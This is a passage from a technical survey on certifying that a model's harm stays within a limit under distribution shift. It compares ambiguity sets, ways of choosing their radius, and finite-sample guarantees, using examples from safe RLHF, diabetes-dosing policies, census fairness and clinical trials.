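The weights are also valid only if the old policy sometimes took each action the new one would take, and if the records include everything the old policy's choices depended on. If doctors gave the drug to patients who looked healthier and did not record how healthy they looked, the estimate is too low even without a shift.

### A language model's average harm

A developer can avoid relying on old records by running the new policy on held-out inputs, as Chittepu and colleagues do with a language model and a learned cost model. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, their algorithm never returned a model that broke the limit. If the trials were independent, that would be just enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, but the trials resampled the same data. Every candidate also passed the held-out test, so the trials don't show whether the test rejects bad models.

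In a single run at each of five limits from 0 down to −12, the algorithm always returned a model within the limit. Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a held-out test, produced models that exceeded the two strictest limits. These limits are hard to interpret because the cost model's training depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score would not change the training, so a limit of 0 has no fixed meaning.

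Their guarantee assumes that the distribution of prompts doesn't change. One could relax this assumption to allow shifts within a χ² ball of radius ρ by adding √(ρV) to the average cost, where V is the variance of the costs. With a standard deviation of 4 and a radius of 0.1, the certificate would rise by about 1.3.

### Policies for unseen patients

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured what happens when constraints hold only in training. They used eight algorithms that learn a policy by trial and error while limiting a safety cost. The policies recommended insulin doses and meals to simulated patients with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on others with the same type of diabetes, whose bodies responded differently to insulin and food.

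The targets were to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 80% of the time, and to keep a clinical risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average on the training patients, and the eighth failed. On unseen patients, the seven that had passed missed both targets. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to between 74% and 78%, and their risk index rose to between 5.7 and 6.6.

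A held-out test on the training patient's data would not have caught this, because those data contain no variation between patients. Reweighting them would model the shift poorly for the same reason. Ranges for quantities such as insulin sensitivity would describe it more directly, much like the limits that Thams and colleagues place on named mechanisms.

Kwon and colleagues instead added a shield that checks each recommendation before the patient receives it. A model adapted to the patient predicts glucose over the next two hours, and the shield penalises actions predicted to take it below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the clinical limit of 70. They prove that if the prediction is at most 10 too high with a given probability, a permitted action keeps glucose above 70 with at least that probability. This is an added margin like those Long and colleagues analyse, and it depends on the prediction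 errors staying within 10 for new patients. The shield they tested is also weaker than the theorem requires, because it makes risky actions less likely without ruling them out. It also suspends its predictive check when glucose is between 60 and 80.

It still helped most policies. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the two largest gains in time in range were about 14 percentage points, which brought those policies to 93% and 95%. For type 2 patients without pumps, time in range rose with all eight algorithms, but with three of them glucose levels also became more variable, which has its own risks.

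## How conservative each set is

Ambiguity sets are easiest to compare when applied to one model and one expected change. Suppose a model harms 8% of one group and 3.5% of another. These rates are invented, but the group shares come from Giguere and colleagues' census experiment, where the first group makes up 0.324 of the training population and may make up between 0.162 and 0.661 of the deployment population. The overall harm rate in training is 0.324 × 8% + 0.676 × 3.5% ≈ 5.0%, and the limit is 7%. To leave out sampling error, assume the developer knows these rates exactly.

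### The same model under different sets

If only the shares can change, the worst population has the largest permitted share of the first group. Its harm rate is 0.661 × 8% + 0.339 × 3.5% ≈ 6.5%, so the model passes.

A fair comparison needs an f-divergence ball that contains the same populations. In a demographic shift every member of group t has the same weight, q_t/p_t, so the divergence of Q from P is just the divergence between the two lists of shares:

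D_f(Q‖P) = 𝔼_P[f(w)] = Σ_t p_t · f(q_t / p_t).

Taturyan and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler case of this identity. For χ² and two groups, the sum is (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)), where p and q are the old and new shares of the first group. It equals 0.12 at the lower end of the interval and 0.337²/0.219 ≈ 0.52 at the upper end, so the smallest χ² ball containing every permitted mix has radius 0.52. The variance of the harm is 0.047, so the worst case over that ball is 5.0% + √(0.52 × 0.047) ≈ 20.6%, and the model fails by a wide margin.

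The other sets give different figures for the same model. Each set in the table is the smallest of its kind that contains every permitted mix.

| Set | Size needed | Worst-case harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals on group shares | 0.162 to 0.661 | 6.5% |
| Weights of at most 1/α | α = 0.49 | 10.1% |
| χ² ball | 0.52 | 20.6% |
| Kullback-Leibler ball | 0.24 | 25.6% |
| Squared Hellinger ball | 0.12 | 29.0% |
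| Total variation ball | 0.34 | 38.7% |

The set with bounded weights comes closest to the demographic certificate. No case in it can become more than 2.04 times as common, the same factor by which the largest permitted shift increases the first group. In the worst case over the χ² ball, harmed cases become 4.2 times as common.

The gap between 6.5% and 20.6% has a simple source. Harm varies from person to person partly because the groups have different rates, but mostly because the model harms some members of a group and not others. The χ² formula uses the total variance. If only the shares can change, only the variance between the groups' rates matters, as Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, show. Writing h_t for the harm rate of group t and h for the overall rate, they give the worst case over all demographic mixes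 within a χ² radius ρ, if ρ is not too large, as

h + √ρ · √( Σ_t p_t (h_t − h)² ).

With ρ = 0.52, this is again 6.5%. The variance between the two groups is 0.00044, less than 1% of the total variance, so the margin is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 15.6 for the full ball.

The ratio between the two certificates is larger for rarer harms. If both harm rates were a tenth as high, the demographic certificate would also be a tenth as high, at 0.65%, but the χ² certificate would fall only to 5.6%.

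With the limit fixed at 7%, the demographic certificate tolerates more demographic change than the χ² certificate. It passes the model for any share of the first group up to 78%. The χ² certificate passes the model only up to a radius of 0.0088, which covers shares from 28% to 37%.

Small groups require especially large balls. The Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.37 covers shares from 10% to 90% for a group that makes up half of the training population. For a group that makes up a fifth, Taturyan and colleagues calculate that the same range requires a radius of 1.15. At that radius, a model with a 5% failure rate has a certificate of about 60%.

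### When the rates within groups change

The demographic certificate of 6.5% assumes that the two groups' harm rates stay at 8% and 3.5%. If the first group's rate rises to 12% and its share to 0.661, the overall harm rate is about 9.1%, and the model exceeds the limit in deployment even though it passed certification. The χ² certificate of 20.6% is still above the true rate.

However, the χ² guarantee doesn't quite cover this example. The rise in the harm rate brings the divergence to at least 0.55, so the population lies just outside the ball of radius 0.52. A radius of 0.55 would raise the certificate to 21.0%. If the first group's share reaches only 65%, and its harm rate rises to 12% purely because harmed and unharmed members are reweighted, the divergence is 0.51 and the guarantee applies. The overall harm rate is then 9.0%, still well above the demographic certificate's 6.5%.

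A much smaller change would also break the limit. At a share of 0.661, the overall rate reaches 7% once the first group's rate rises from 8% to 8.8%. Relying on the demographic certificate for this model means assuming that the group's rate will not rise by even one percentage point.

Limiting the shift within each group separately, and keeping the interval on shares, gives a certificate between the two. Raising the first group's rate from 8% to 12% requires a χ² divergence of at least 0.022 within that group. If both groups may shift by that much, the second group's rate can reach 6.2%, and the worst case over all permitted shares is 10.0%. This set includes the harmful population, and its certificate is about half the χ² ball's but still exceeds 7%. To pass, the developer would have to lower the limit within each group to about 0.0005, which lets the two rates rise only to 8.6% and 3.9%.

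Most of this saving would disappear if the groups shared one radius, as the cells do in Kang and colleagues' Hellinger certificates.

### Wasserstein balls and demographic sets

A Wasserstein ball doesn't belong in the table, because it may contain none of the permitted mixes other than P. The Wasserstein distance depends on a cost for turning one case into another. *From Fragile to Certified*, which uses a Wasserstein ball as its ambiguity set, sets an infinite cost for changing a person's group or true outcome. Every population in its ball therefore has the same proportions of groups and outcomes as P, however large the radius. The demographic set allows those proportions to change but keeps the distribution of features within each group fixed. The two sets have only P in common, so neither contains the other.

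The sets' radii don't show which set is more conservative either, because the worst case at a given radius depends on how many people are near the decision boundary. Suppose harm means a wrong decision, and people with correct decisions lie near the boundary at a density of 2% of the population per 0.1 units of distance. For a given average move, the harm rate rises most when the nearest people cross. Those within a distance d of it make up a share 0.2d of the population and have to move d/2 on average, which adds 0.1d² to the average move over the whole population. If the radius r limits that average, a share √(0.4r) can cross. At r = 0.0005 that is 1.4%, which raises the worst-case harm rate from 5% to 6.4%, slightly below the demographic certificate. At four times that density, twice as many people could cross, and the same radius would give 7.8%.

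A finite cost for changing group would bring demographic shifts into the ball, but at a high price. Let κ be the cost of changing a person's group, and let D be the average cost of also giving members of the second group the features and outcomes of the first. Raising the first group's share from 0.324 to 0.661 converts 33.7% of the population. For an average-cost Wasserstein ball, the radius must be at least

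r = 0.337 · (κ + D).

A ball of this size also allows many other changes. Even if κ is close to zero, D = 1 gives a radius of 0.337. If the first density above continued far from the boundary, moving people's features within that radius would raise the harm rate to about 42%.

The problem is even worse for demographic parity. Suppose a model ignores group membership and approves half of each group. A true demographic shift between these groups leaves the parity gap at zero. With a finite κ, the ball also contains the population in which 33.7% of people change group but are otherwise unchanged. If they are all approved members of the second group, the first group's approval rate rises to 75%, the second's falls to almost zero, and the gap is 75 percentage points. An infinite cost excludes this population. *From Fragile to Certified* justifies that cost as absolute trust in the recorded groups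 and outcomes. The infinite cost rules out errors in the records, but also any change in the population's make-up.

### Does the ball add anything to ordinary training?

Hu and colleagues raised a more basic objection to f-divergence balls. They proved that the worst-case classification error over a ball ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, until the worst case reaches 100%. This follows from the worst-case formula for failure rates, which depends only on the ordinary rate and rises with it. Minimizing the worst-case error therefore selects the classifier with the lowest ordinary error.

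Developers usually train with a smooth substitute for the error count, such as the logistic loss, and two further theorems cover this case. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, robust training has a solution that makes the same decisions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With finite data and a restricted model that outputs a single number, any stationary point of robust training is a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. Hu and colleagues argue that the steeper loss mainly makes the classifier sensitive to outliers.

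Their remedy is to have the user sort the training data into categories and to assume that only the proportions of the categories can change. Shifty makes the same assumption, but it limits the proportions with intervals instead of a divergence. The worst-case error then depends on how errors are distributed over the categories, and minimizing it is no longer equivalent to ordinary training.

One experiment compared ordinary, f-divergence and structured training on eight datasets, using linear models, a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.5 and 50 random splits of the data. On the Adult dataset, with the two outcomes as the categories, ordinary and f-divergence training both had a worst-case error of 30.4% over changes in the outcome proportions. Structured training reduced this to 19.1% but raised ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. Across all twelve combinations of dataset and categories, structured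 training had the lowest worst-case error in eleven and was practically level with ordinary training in the other. F-divergence training did worse than ordinary training in nine. Structured training was expected to do well because the test measured exactly the kind of shift it had trained for, so the poor results of f-divergence training are more informative.

An f-divergence certificate is still valid despite these results. The theorems concern which classifier training selects, while a certificate bounds the harm of a classifier that is already trained, and 20.6% is a correct bound for every population in the ball. But the ranking result shows that such a certificate adds little information. For a yes-or-no harm, testing a model against a 7% limit with a χ² radius of 0.52 is the same as testing its ordinary harm rate against a limit of 0.76%, because a model with that ordinary rate has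 a worst case of 7%.

The χ² certificate also doesn't depend on which group is harmed. A model that harms 15.3% of the first group and nobody in the second has an overall harm rate of 5.0%, so its χ² certificate is 20.6%, the same as the original model's. A model that harms 5.0% of each group also has a χ² certificate of 20.6%. Only the demographic certificates of these two models differ, at 10.1% for the first and 5.0% for the second, because the first model's overall harm rate rises as the first group grows.

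The equivalence extends to a rate among a fixed set of people, such as false positives among women with a negative outcome, because the worst case depends only on the size of that set and the model's rate within it. It doesn't extend to harms that take many values, because their worst case depends on the spread of the harm as well as its average. It also doesn't extend to disparities, because their worst case depends on each group's approval rate as well as the gap.

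Hu and colleagues' result also weakens the case for training against the ball to pass the later test. If the harm is a yes-or-no event, the model most likely to pass is the one with the lowest ordinary rate of harm. A steeper loss can still help a restricted model when the hard cases are rare and not just noise. In Duchi and Namkoong's digit experiment, for example, robust training reduced errors on typed digits.

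*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 45 methods, including several kinds of robust training, on naturally occurring shifts in tabular data. In this broader test, however, the robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its tuning affected performance more than the choice of ambiguity set or its radius. The choice of set matters more for a certificate, where the model is fixed and changing the set alone moved the result from 6.5% to 38.7%.

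### Shifts in real data

The protection the demographic certificate gives in practice depends on how often relations within groups change. Fairness researchers have paid most attention to shifts that leave the relation between features and outcomes unchanged. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists 26 methods, of which eleven address only covariate shift and only three address any change in outcomes given features.

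Liu, Wang and colleagues warned in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift. In the 2025 revision of that study, Wang and colleagues examined 172 pairs of populations from eight tabular datasets and found that the most common shifts were changes in the outcome given the features (Y given X).

The exact proportion is less certain. The first version attributed most of the large drops in accuracy to changes in Y given X, but gave the share as 80% in one place and 87.2% in another. It also referred to 169 pairs with a significant drop, but in the published version 169 is the number of all possible pairs. The cause also varied with the kind of shift. For the shift from 2010 to 2017, changes in Y given X accounted for only 13% of the drop.

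These results count against the demographic assumption only if the model's features include the group. In that case, a change in group shares can't alter Y given X, so any change in Y given X violates the assumption. If the features leave out the group, a change in group shares alone can alter Y given X. Suppose that among people with the same recorded features, 80% of one group and 60% of the other repay their loans. With equal numbers from each group, 70% repay overall. If the second group grows to four-fifths of these people, the overall rate falls to 64%, even though nothing has changed within either group.

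The assumption can also fail when Y given X stays the same, because it requires the distribution of features within each group to stay fixed as well. A count of changes in Y given X would miss such cases. Chen and colleagues' census test suggests these cases are common, since several features were much more likely than income to have shifted between states.

Taturyan and colleagues provide a more direct test. They trained a model on Californian census data so that its overall approval rate would stay near a target for any racial composition, then applied it in 11 other states. If the states had differed only in racial composition, the rate should have been almost the same everywhere. It stayed closer to the target than the competing methods' rates did, but still varied with the share of white residents. Taturyan and colleagues note that the differences between states do not exactly follow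 their model of demographic shift.

All this evidence comes from tabular data, much of it from the US census, and the larger studies measure losses of accuracy, which don't show how far a particular group's harm rate has moved. The evidence suggests that an exact demographic shift is unlikely in many applications, but a developer can't use it to determine whether the departure from one is large enough to break a given limit.

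### Measuring the change within groups

For a particular use, past changes in similar populations could answer that question. A hospital network could take one fixed model, apply it to records from several hospitals or years, and calculate each group's share and harm rate in each population. If the rates are h_t before a change and h′_t after it, the change in overall harm splits exactly into two parts:

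Σ_t (q_t − p_t)·h_t + Σ_t q_t·(h′_t − h_t).

The first sum is the effect of the new shares at the old rates, and the second is the effect of the new rates. In the example where the first group's rate rises to 12%, overall harm rises by 4.2 percentage points. The new shares account for 1.5 points and the group's higher rate for 2.6, which don't add up to 4.2 because of rounding.

The developer then compares the second part with the slack in the demographic certificate, which here is about half a percentage point (the difference between 6.5% and 7%). If changes within groups have regularly added more than that, a pass on the demographic certificate means little. If they have stayed well below it in many comparable changes, there is a good case for relying on the demographic certificate, and rejecting the model because of the 20.6% figure would mean giving up a usable model to protect against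 shifts that have not occurred. The overall harm rates in the same records also show how far the ball's certificate exceeds any rate seen so far.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a loss of performance into a part due to changes in the features and a part due to changes in Y given X. In case studies on predicting employment from census data, it uses the split to choose a remedy, such as reweighting existing data, recording a missing feature or collecting new data from the target population. The split could also help with certification. If a group's harm rate rose because one recorded feature became more common, the developer can divide the group by that feature and state intervals for the smaller groups. If outcomes changed among people with the same features, dividing by those features won't restore the assumption, and the set has to allow for a shift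 within the groups.

Measuring an approval rate requires only the model's decisions, while measuring an error rate requires true outcomes, which may take years to arrive for loans or some diseases. Detecting small changes also requires large samples. With 5,000 members of the first group in each of two populations, the difference between two harm rates near 8% has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so the 0.8-point rise that would break the 7% limit would be too small to detect reliably.

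## How the radius is chosen

Choosing the size of an ambiguity set means making an assumption about future data. If the set is a ball, that assumption is a single number, the radius. Developers often use one radius to cover both sampling error and distribution shift, although the two require very different sizes.

### Sampling error and shift

Without shift, the radius only has to cover the difference between the sample and P, and Duchi and colleagues derive the required size. For a one-sided 95% bound on a mean, the χ² radius around P_n is about 2.7/n, or 0.00027 for 10,000 cases. The 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the normal quantile for such a bound, so this radius adds 1.645 standard errors to the mean, as a normal approximation would. With 10,000 cases, an observed failure rate of 5% gets an upper bound of 5.4%.

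A ball of radius 0.00027 lets a group that makes up half the population grow by only 0.8 percentage points. The demographic interval in the previous section needed a radius of 0.52, roughly 1,900 times as large, and more training data would not reduce that radius.

Cross-validation doesn't solve the problem. The developer tries several radii and keeps the one whose model does best on held-out data, but those data also come from the training distribution P. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that most theoretical guarantees for robust training need a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so the method protects against overfitting but not against a sizeable shift.

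With a Wasserstein ball, a developer who faces both sampling error and distribution shift can add the two radii, because the distance from P_n to Q is at most the distance from P_n to P plus the distance from P to Q. The χ² divergence doesn't obey this rule, so the radius of a χ² ball covers only the shift, and the confidence bound on the harm under P accounts for sampling error. The sampling part of the Wasserstein radius can be very large when there are many features, as the next section explains.

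### Radii from demographic intervals

One source for a shift radius is a set of stated intervals for the groups' shares. The developer takes the smallest ball that contains every permitted mix, which is how the figure of 0.52 arose. At the largest permitted share, however, that ball has no room for any change within the groups. To make room, let ρ_t be the largest χ² divergence allowed within group t. A case's weight is the product of its group's weight and its weight within the group, so the radius for given shares is

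ρ = Σ_t (q_t² / p_t) · (1 + ρ_t) − 1.

With a limit of 0.1 within both groups, the radius rises from 0.52 to 0.67, and the certificate for the previous section's model rises from 20.6% to 22.7%.

This radius is valid if the shares stay in their intervals and the change within each group stays within its limit. Population forecasts can support the first condition but not the second. A developer who can justify both conditions does not need the ball, since applying the limits directly to each group gives the same model a certificate of 14.1%.

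### Radii from past changes

A developer with records from several years or places can measure how far apart those past populations were and set the radius to the largest distance, or a multiple of it. This is valid if the next change is no larger than the radius. If the records span ten years without a recession, the developer can't use them to justify a radius for a recession.

The measured distance may also be too small. Developers usually compare populations on only a few recorded characteristics, which can lower an f-divergence but never raise it. If a group's share moved from 50% to 55%, the χ² divergence was at least 0.01, but changes within the groups could have made it much larger. When features are continuous, a developer with a sample from each population can show that a radius was too small, but can't show that it was large enough without further assumptions.

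When there are many past changes, a conformal quantile can attach a probability to the radius. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, does this for Wasserstein balls whose centre may be any predicted distribution, not just P_n:

1. Fit a model that predicts how far the centre lies from the true distribution, using features such as the sample size.
2. On T other past problems, record the true distance minus the predicted one.
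3. Sort these T errors in ascending order, take the one in position (T + 1)(1 − β), rounded up, and add it to the prediction for the new problem.

The ball then contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β if the past problems and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 past problems. Guo's test on real stock and fund returns had only 12, so the radius was infinite because the rule required a 13th error.

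When the method is applied to distribution shift, each past problem is a past change of population, and β is the chance that the next change exceeds the radius. The total chance of certifying a model that breaks the constraint can therefore reach β + δ. The method also requires the true distances in the past problems. Guo notes that nobody observes these in an ordinary application with a single environment, so the method needs simulated problems, repeated environments or a substitute measure with a controlled error.

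Guo tested the method on 25,000 simulated stocking problems, in which a seller orders goods before knowing the demand. The balls contained the true distribution in 95.5% of them, with an average radius of 10.0. A fixed rule reached 99.1% but needed an average radius of 26.6. The conformal step did not improve the rate here, because the predicted radius already reached 95.6% without it. In simulated investment problems, the step raised the rate from 80.9% to 95.3%. These rates are averages over different conditions. In the stocking problems, the rate ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% depending on the combination of demand type and sample size, so protection in one kind of deployment can be much weaker than the average suggests.

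A further test used 1,000 simulated problems in each of four conditions. The target was for 95% of the balls to contain the true distribution. The table gives the share that did, based on a numerical approximation of the distance.

| Condition | Ball around the sample | Ball around a prediction from features |
|---|---|---|
| Features like those in past problems | 95.3% | 94.7% |
| Unusually low features | 95.5% | 91.0% |
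| Unusually high features | 95.5% | 76.2% |
| Wrong predictive model | 68.9% | 19.4% |

Exchangeability fails in the last three conditions, where performance degraded most with the more elaborate centre. In a sequence of 1,500 observations with an abrupt change, a fixed conformal rule covered the truth 59.3% of the time, while a rule that kept adjusting the radius reached 94.9%. The adjusting rule needed 123 observations after the change to recover, so it can't support a certificate issued before deployment.

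Most of Guo's conclusions concern decision quality. Better calibration did not detectably improve the investment decisions, and in the stocking problems every radius led to the same order because the radius only added a constant to the estimated cost. That constant matters for a certificate because it can push a good model's estimate over the limit.

A ball that contains the true distribution is sufficient to certify a bound, but not necessary. In Guo's investment problems, the smallest balls, with an average radius of 0.029, never contained the true distribution in 4,000 attempts, but their bound on the cost held every time. Guo also proves that a radius calibrated for one particular bound can be smaller than one calibrated to contain the distribution. A developer who has outcomes from enough past populations could instead take the conformal quantile of the past increases in harm, without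 using a distance between distributions. The resulting bound would apply only to that model and constraint.

*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also starts from a high quantile of past forecast errors, but then fine-tunes the radius to improve decisions. This can be sensible for an investor, but for a certificate it risks shrinking the radius below the quantile that justified it.

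### Data from the deployment population

A labelled sample from deployment removes the need for a shift radius, because the developer can run the held-out test on it. But the sample may be small, and with 100 cases Hoeffding's margin is 12 percentage points. If outcomes take years to arrive, the early data contain only features and decisions. A radius based on these data is valid if the distribution of outcomes given the features hasn't changed and the population doesn't change again after the sample is taken.

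*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) uses new outcomes to correct the ball instead of enlarging it. The method starts with a model that predicts a whole distribution for an outcome, such as the length of a power cut. For each held-out case, it computes the probability that the model gave to outcomes no larger than the actual one. If the predictions were right, these probabilities would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Where they are not, the method moves the ball's centre and changes the scale used to measure distance from it.

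Their theorem gives a radius equal to the range of the outcome times the sum of two errors. The first is the error in the estimated correction, and the second is the simulation error, √(ln(4/β) / 2m), where m is the number of outcomes simulated from the model. For power cuts capped at 48 hours, with β = 0.1 and m = 1,000, the simulation error adds 2.1 hours to the radius. Both errors vanish as the data and simulations grow, so the radius accounts for sampling error. It assumes that the held-out cases come independently from the distribution the decision maker will face, and it makes no allowance for a later shift.

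Zhou and colleagues measured regret, the extra loss compared with the best possible decision. In four synthetic settings, each with a different fault in the predictive model, regret generally fell as the calibration data grew. Retraining the model became competitive only when the fault was a simple shift in the average. On records of power cuts in Indianapolis from 2014 to 2024, the corrected balls gave lower and steadier regret than ordinary Wasserstein balls over most of the period. None of these tests involved a constraint. In all of them, the authors tuned the size of the balls on separate or earlier data to reach 90% coverage, so the results don't test the theorem's radius.

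### Knowing only the size or only the direction

A developer may know how far the population will move but not in which direction, or know the direction but not the distance. Li and colleagues compare two training methods in these situations. One minimises the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball. The other, robust satisficing, sets an acceptable loss ℓ₀ on the sample and looks for the decision with the smallest slope k such that the loss under any distribution at distance d from the sample is at most ℓ₀ + k·d.

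If the size of the shift is known, a ball of that radius around P contains Q, and the paper's error bound is lower for training against the ball than for satisficing. In the paper's simulation, a seller's average demand for two products moved by a known amount in 500 random directions. Training against the ball gave lower losses overall than satisficing, which did worse than ordinary training. If the direction is known but the developer badly underestimates the size, the bound is lower for satisficing, because its limit on the slope also applies outside the ball.

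In another simulation, ten shops ordered stock before a rise in demand. When early orders cost only 5 per unit, compared with 30 for emergency orders, and the developer overestimated the rise, training against the ball cost much more than either alternative. A radius that is too large can therefore also lead to worse decisions.

The theory is weaker evidence than the simulations, since a smaller upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself is smaller. In the paper's worked example, training against any ball of radius below 1 leads to the same decision as ordinary training.

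These comparisons also concern decision quality. In certification, a ball describes exactly the knowledge of a shift's size, but knowing its direction can allow a model to be certified against much larger shifts. The previous section's model passes only up to a χ² radius of 0.0088 if the shift can take any direction, but up to a divergence of 0.94 if the only possible change is growth in the first group.

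### A stated tolerance in clinical trials

The closest parallel to constraint certification comes from medicine, where regulators limit the rate of false positives. A trial with few control patients can borrow controls from an older trial, but if the two populations differ, a useless treatment may look effective. In *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Kimura and Tamano (2026) assume that the older population lies within a Wasserstein distance r of the current one, so the average outcome of the controls can differ by at most r. If the borrowed patients have weight w in the control average, the bias is at most w·r, and the method subtracts this amount before testing for an effect. It chooses the w that maximizes the worst-case chance of detecting a real effect.

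Kimura and Tamano prove that in large samples the false positive rate stays within its limit whenever the older trial's population is inside the ball of radius r. In simulations with 200 patients from the current trial, 500 from the older one and a false positive limit of 2.5%, they set r to 1.5 times the measured distance between the trials. When the trials matched, the method detected a real effect 77% of the time, compared with 40% without borrowing the older data. As the older trial's patients differed more in their characteristics and their response to treatment, pooling all the data eventually led to false positives in every run. The new method stopped borrowing, and its false positive rate peaked at 2.7%, the same as without borrowing. No theorem supports the factor of 1.5, and Kimura and Tamano leave a valid way of estimating r from data to future work.

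The real example, a trial of a drug for colorectal cancer, is less reassuring. Tumours responded in 12.8% of the current controls and 36.7% of the historical controls. With r = 0, the method borrowed the equivalent of 294 historical controls, and the estimated benefit of the drug fell from 15.6 to 6.5 percentage points. With r = 0.05 it borrowed 12, and from r = 0.10 onwards none. The observed gap of 0.239 exceeds every radius at which the method borrowed, so the data contradict the assumption behind the guarantee in all of those cases. Here the error made the drug look worse, but an equally large gap in the other direction could have made a useless drug look effective.

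### The largest radius that passes

Instead of choosing a radius, the developer can report the largest one at which the constraint still holds. For a χ² ball and a failure rate p below the limit τ, setting the worst case equal to τ gives

ρ_max = (τ − p)² / (p(1 − p)).

A failure rate of 5% and a limit of 10% give a radius of about 0.053. At that radius, a group that makes up half the population can grow to 61.5% of it.

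With a finite sample, the developer uses the upper confidence bound on p in place of p. For 100 failures in 2,000 cases, that bound was 7.7%, which lowers the largest radius to 0.007. Trying many radii requires no correction, because if the bound on p is correct, the certificates at all radii are correct. Robust satisficing allows a similar report for a smooth harm. If the harm at distance d from the sample is at most ℓ₀ + k·d, it stays within the limit τ up to a distance of (τ − ℓ₀)/k.

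Statisticians developed this idea for estimates before applying it to models. Gupta and Rothenhäusler, in *The s-value* (2021), look for the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence that changes the sign of an estimate. The s-value is exp(−divergence), so a value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough. A constraint fits this form because the linear expression 𝔼_Q[(H − τ)·1_E] turns positive exactly when the constraint breaks. For the 5% failure rate and the 10% limit, the divergence is 0.021 and the s-value is 0.98. Another version lets only chosen variables shift. If the chosen variable is group membership, the result is the smallest demographic shift that breaks the constraint.

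*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) lets the shift both reweight cases and alter them, with a separate penalty for each. One example looks for the change with the smallest total penalty that raises a classifier's error from 1% to 30%. The result includes the changed population, so a developer can see which cases the model depends on and judge whether such a population could occur.

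*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers these measures easier to interpret than a worst case over a set whose size was fixed in advance. But readers still have to decide whether 0.053 is large. *The s-value* recommends thresholds that depend on the shift expected between settings, which brings back the question of how much shift to expect. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) notes that its stability measure works best when the training data contain diverse observations. Even a large ρ_max gives no protection against kinds of cases that the data lack.

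### A guarantee or a sensitivity analysis

One view is that, without deployment data, a certificate at a chosen radius is a guarantee with a stated scope, like an engineer's certificate that a bridge holds up to a given load. The proof covers every distribution in the set, and others can dispute the scope. Kimura and Tamano similarly argue that regulators and sponsors can debate a plausible difference between populations more easily than the abstract weight of old data.

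The opposing view is that the result is only a sensitivity analysis, because the confidence level 1 − δ applies to the sample and the claim that Q lies in the set has no probability attached to it. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026) defines a stability radius as the smallest declared change that reverses a conclusion, and stresses that this radius does not measure how likely that change is. Li and colleagues add that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible.

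Both sides accept the same theorem, so the answer depends on how the radius was chosen. A radius set at a conformal quantile of many exchangeable past changes supports a probability for the next deployment. A radius set at the largest of a few past distances supports an informed judgement. A radius that the developer picked after computing ρ_max supports neither, because every model with some slack on P passes at some radius. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* treats the permitted changes and the measure of their size as part of the declared specification, not as settings to adjust after the analysis.

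Opinions also differ on whether demographic intervals are easier to justify than a radius. Demographic shares are easy to forecast and monitor. A university can count its applicants each year and withdraw the model once a group's share leaves its interval, but nobody can monitor a χ² radius over all features in this way. However, a census forecast is no evidence that the characteristics of people within each group will stay the same.

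A radius can be as concrete as the intervals if it concerns a single quantity. For a yes-or-no outcome, Kimura and Tamano's r caps the difference in response rates, which doctors can discuss as readily as a university can discuss its intake. The intervals' advantage comes from using a unit that people can measure and argue about. Limits on the change in each group's harm rate would share that advantage, but checking them requires outcomes, which may arrive only after the harm has occurred.

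## What guarantee survives a finite sample

Most of the certificates so far treat P as known. A developer has only the n cases in P_n, and a bound computed from them can be too low by chance. Several theorems control this risk, but their guarantees differ, and some give no protection once the population changes.

Write Û for the bound that the developer computes from the sample. Each of these guarantees holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample:

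- Coverage: the ball around P_n contains P.
- Shift certificate: Û is at least the worst-case harm over a set around P.
- Bound on P: Û is at least the harm on P itself.

A shift certificate is also a bound on P, because the ambiguity set around P includes P itself. But a bound on P is not necessarily a shift certificate, because it may not hold if the population changes.

Coverage is the most demanding of the three. If the ball contains P, the worst-case harm over the ball bounds the harm on P for every model and every constraint, including models trained on the same data. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call such methods "covering" and contrast them with "empirical" ones, which bound the harm even if the set misses P. They argue that requiring coverage makes the ball larger than it needs to be to bound the harm.

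### The price of covering P

For Wasserstein balls, the standard radius comes from a theorem that Fournier and Guillin proved in 2015. As Liu and colleagues state it, for data with d > 2 dimensions,

Pr( W(P, P_n) > r ) ≤ C · exp(−c·n·r^d)  for r ≤ 1,

where W is the average-distance version and C and c depend on d and P. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the radius that covers sampling error:

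r_n = ( ln(C/δ) / (c·n) )^(1/d).

The radius therefore shrinks like n^(−1/d). The table leaves out the constants and compares this with the usual statistical rate of n^(−1/2).

| Sample size | n^(−1/2) | d = 3 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

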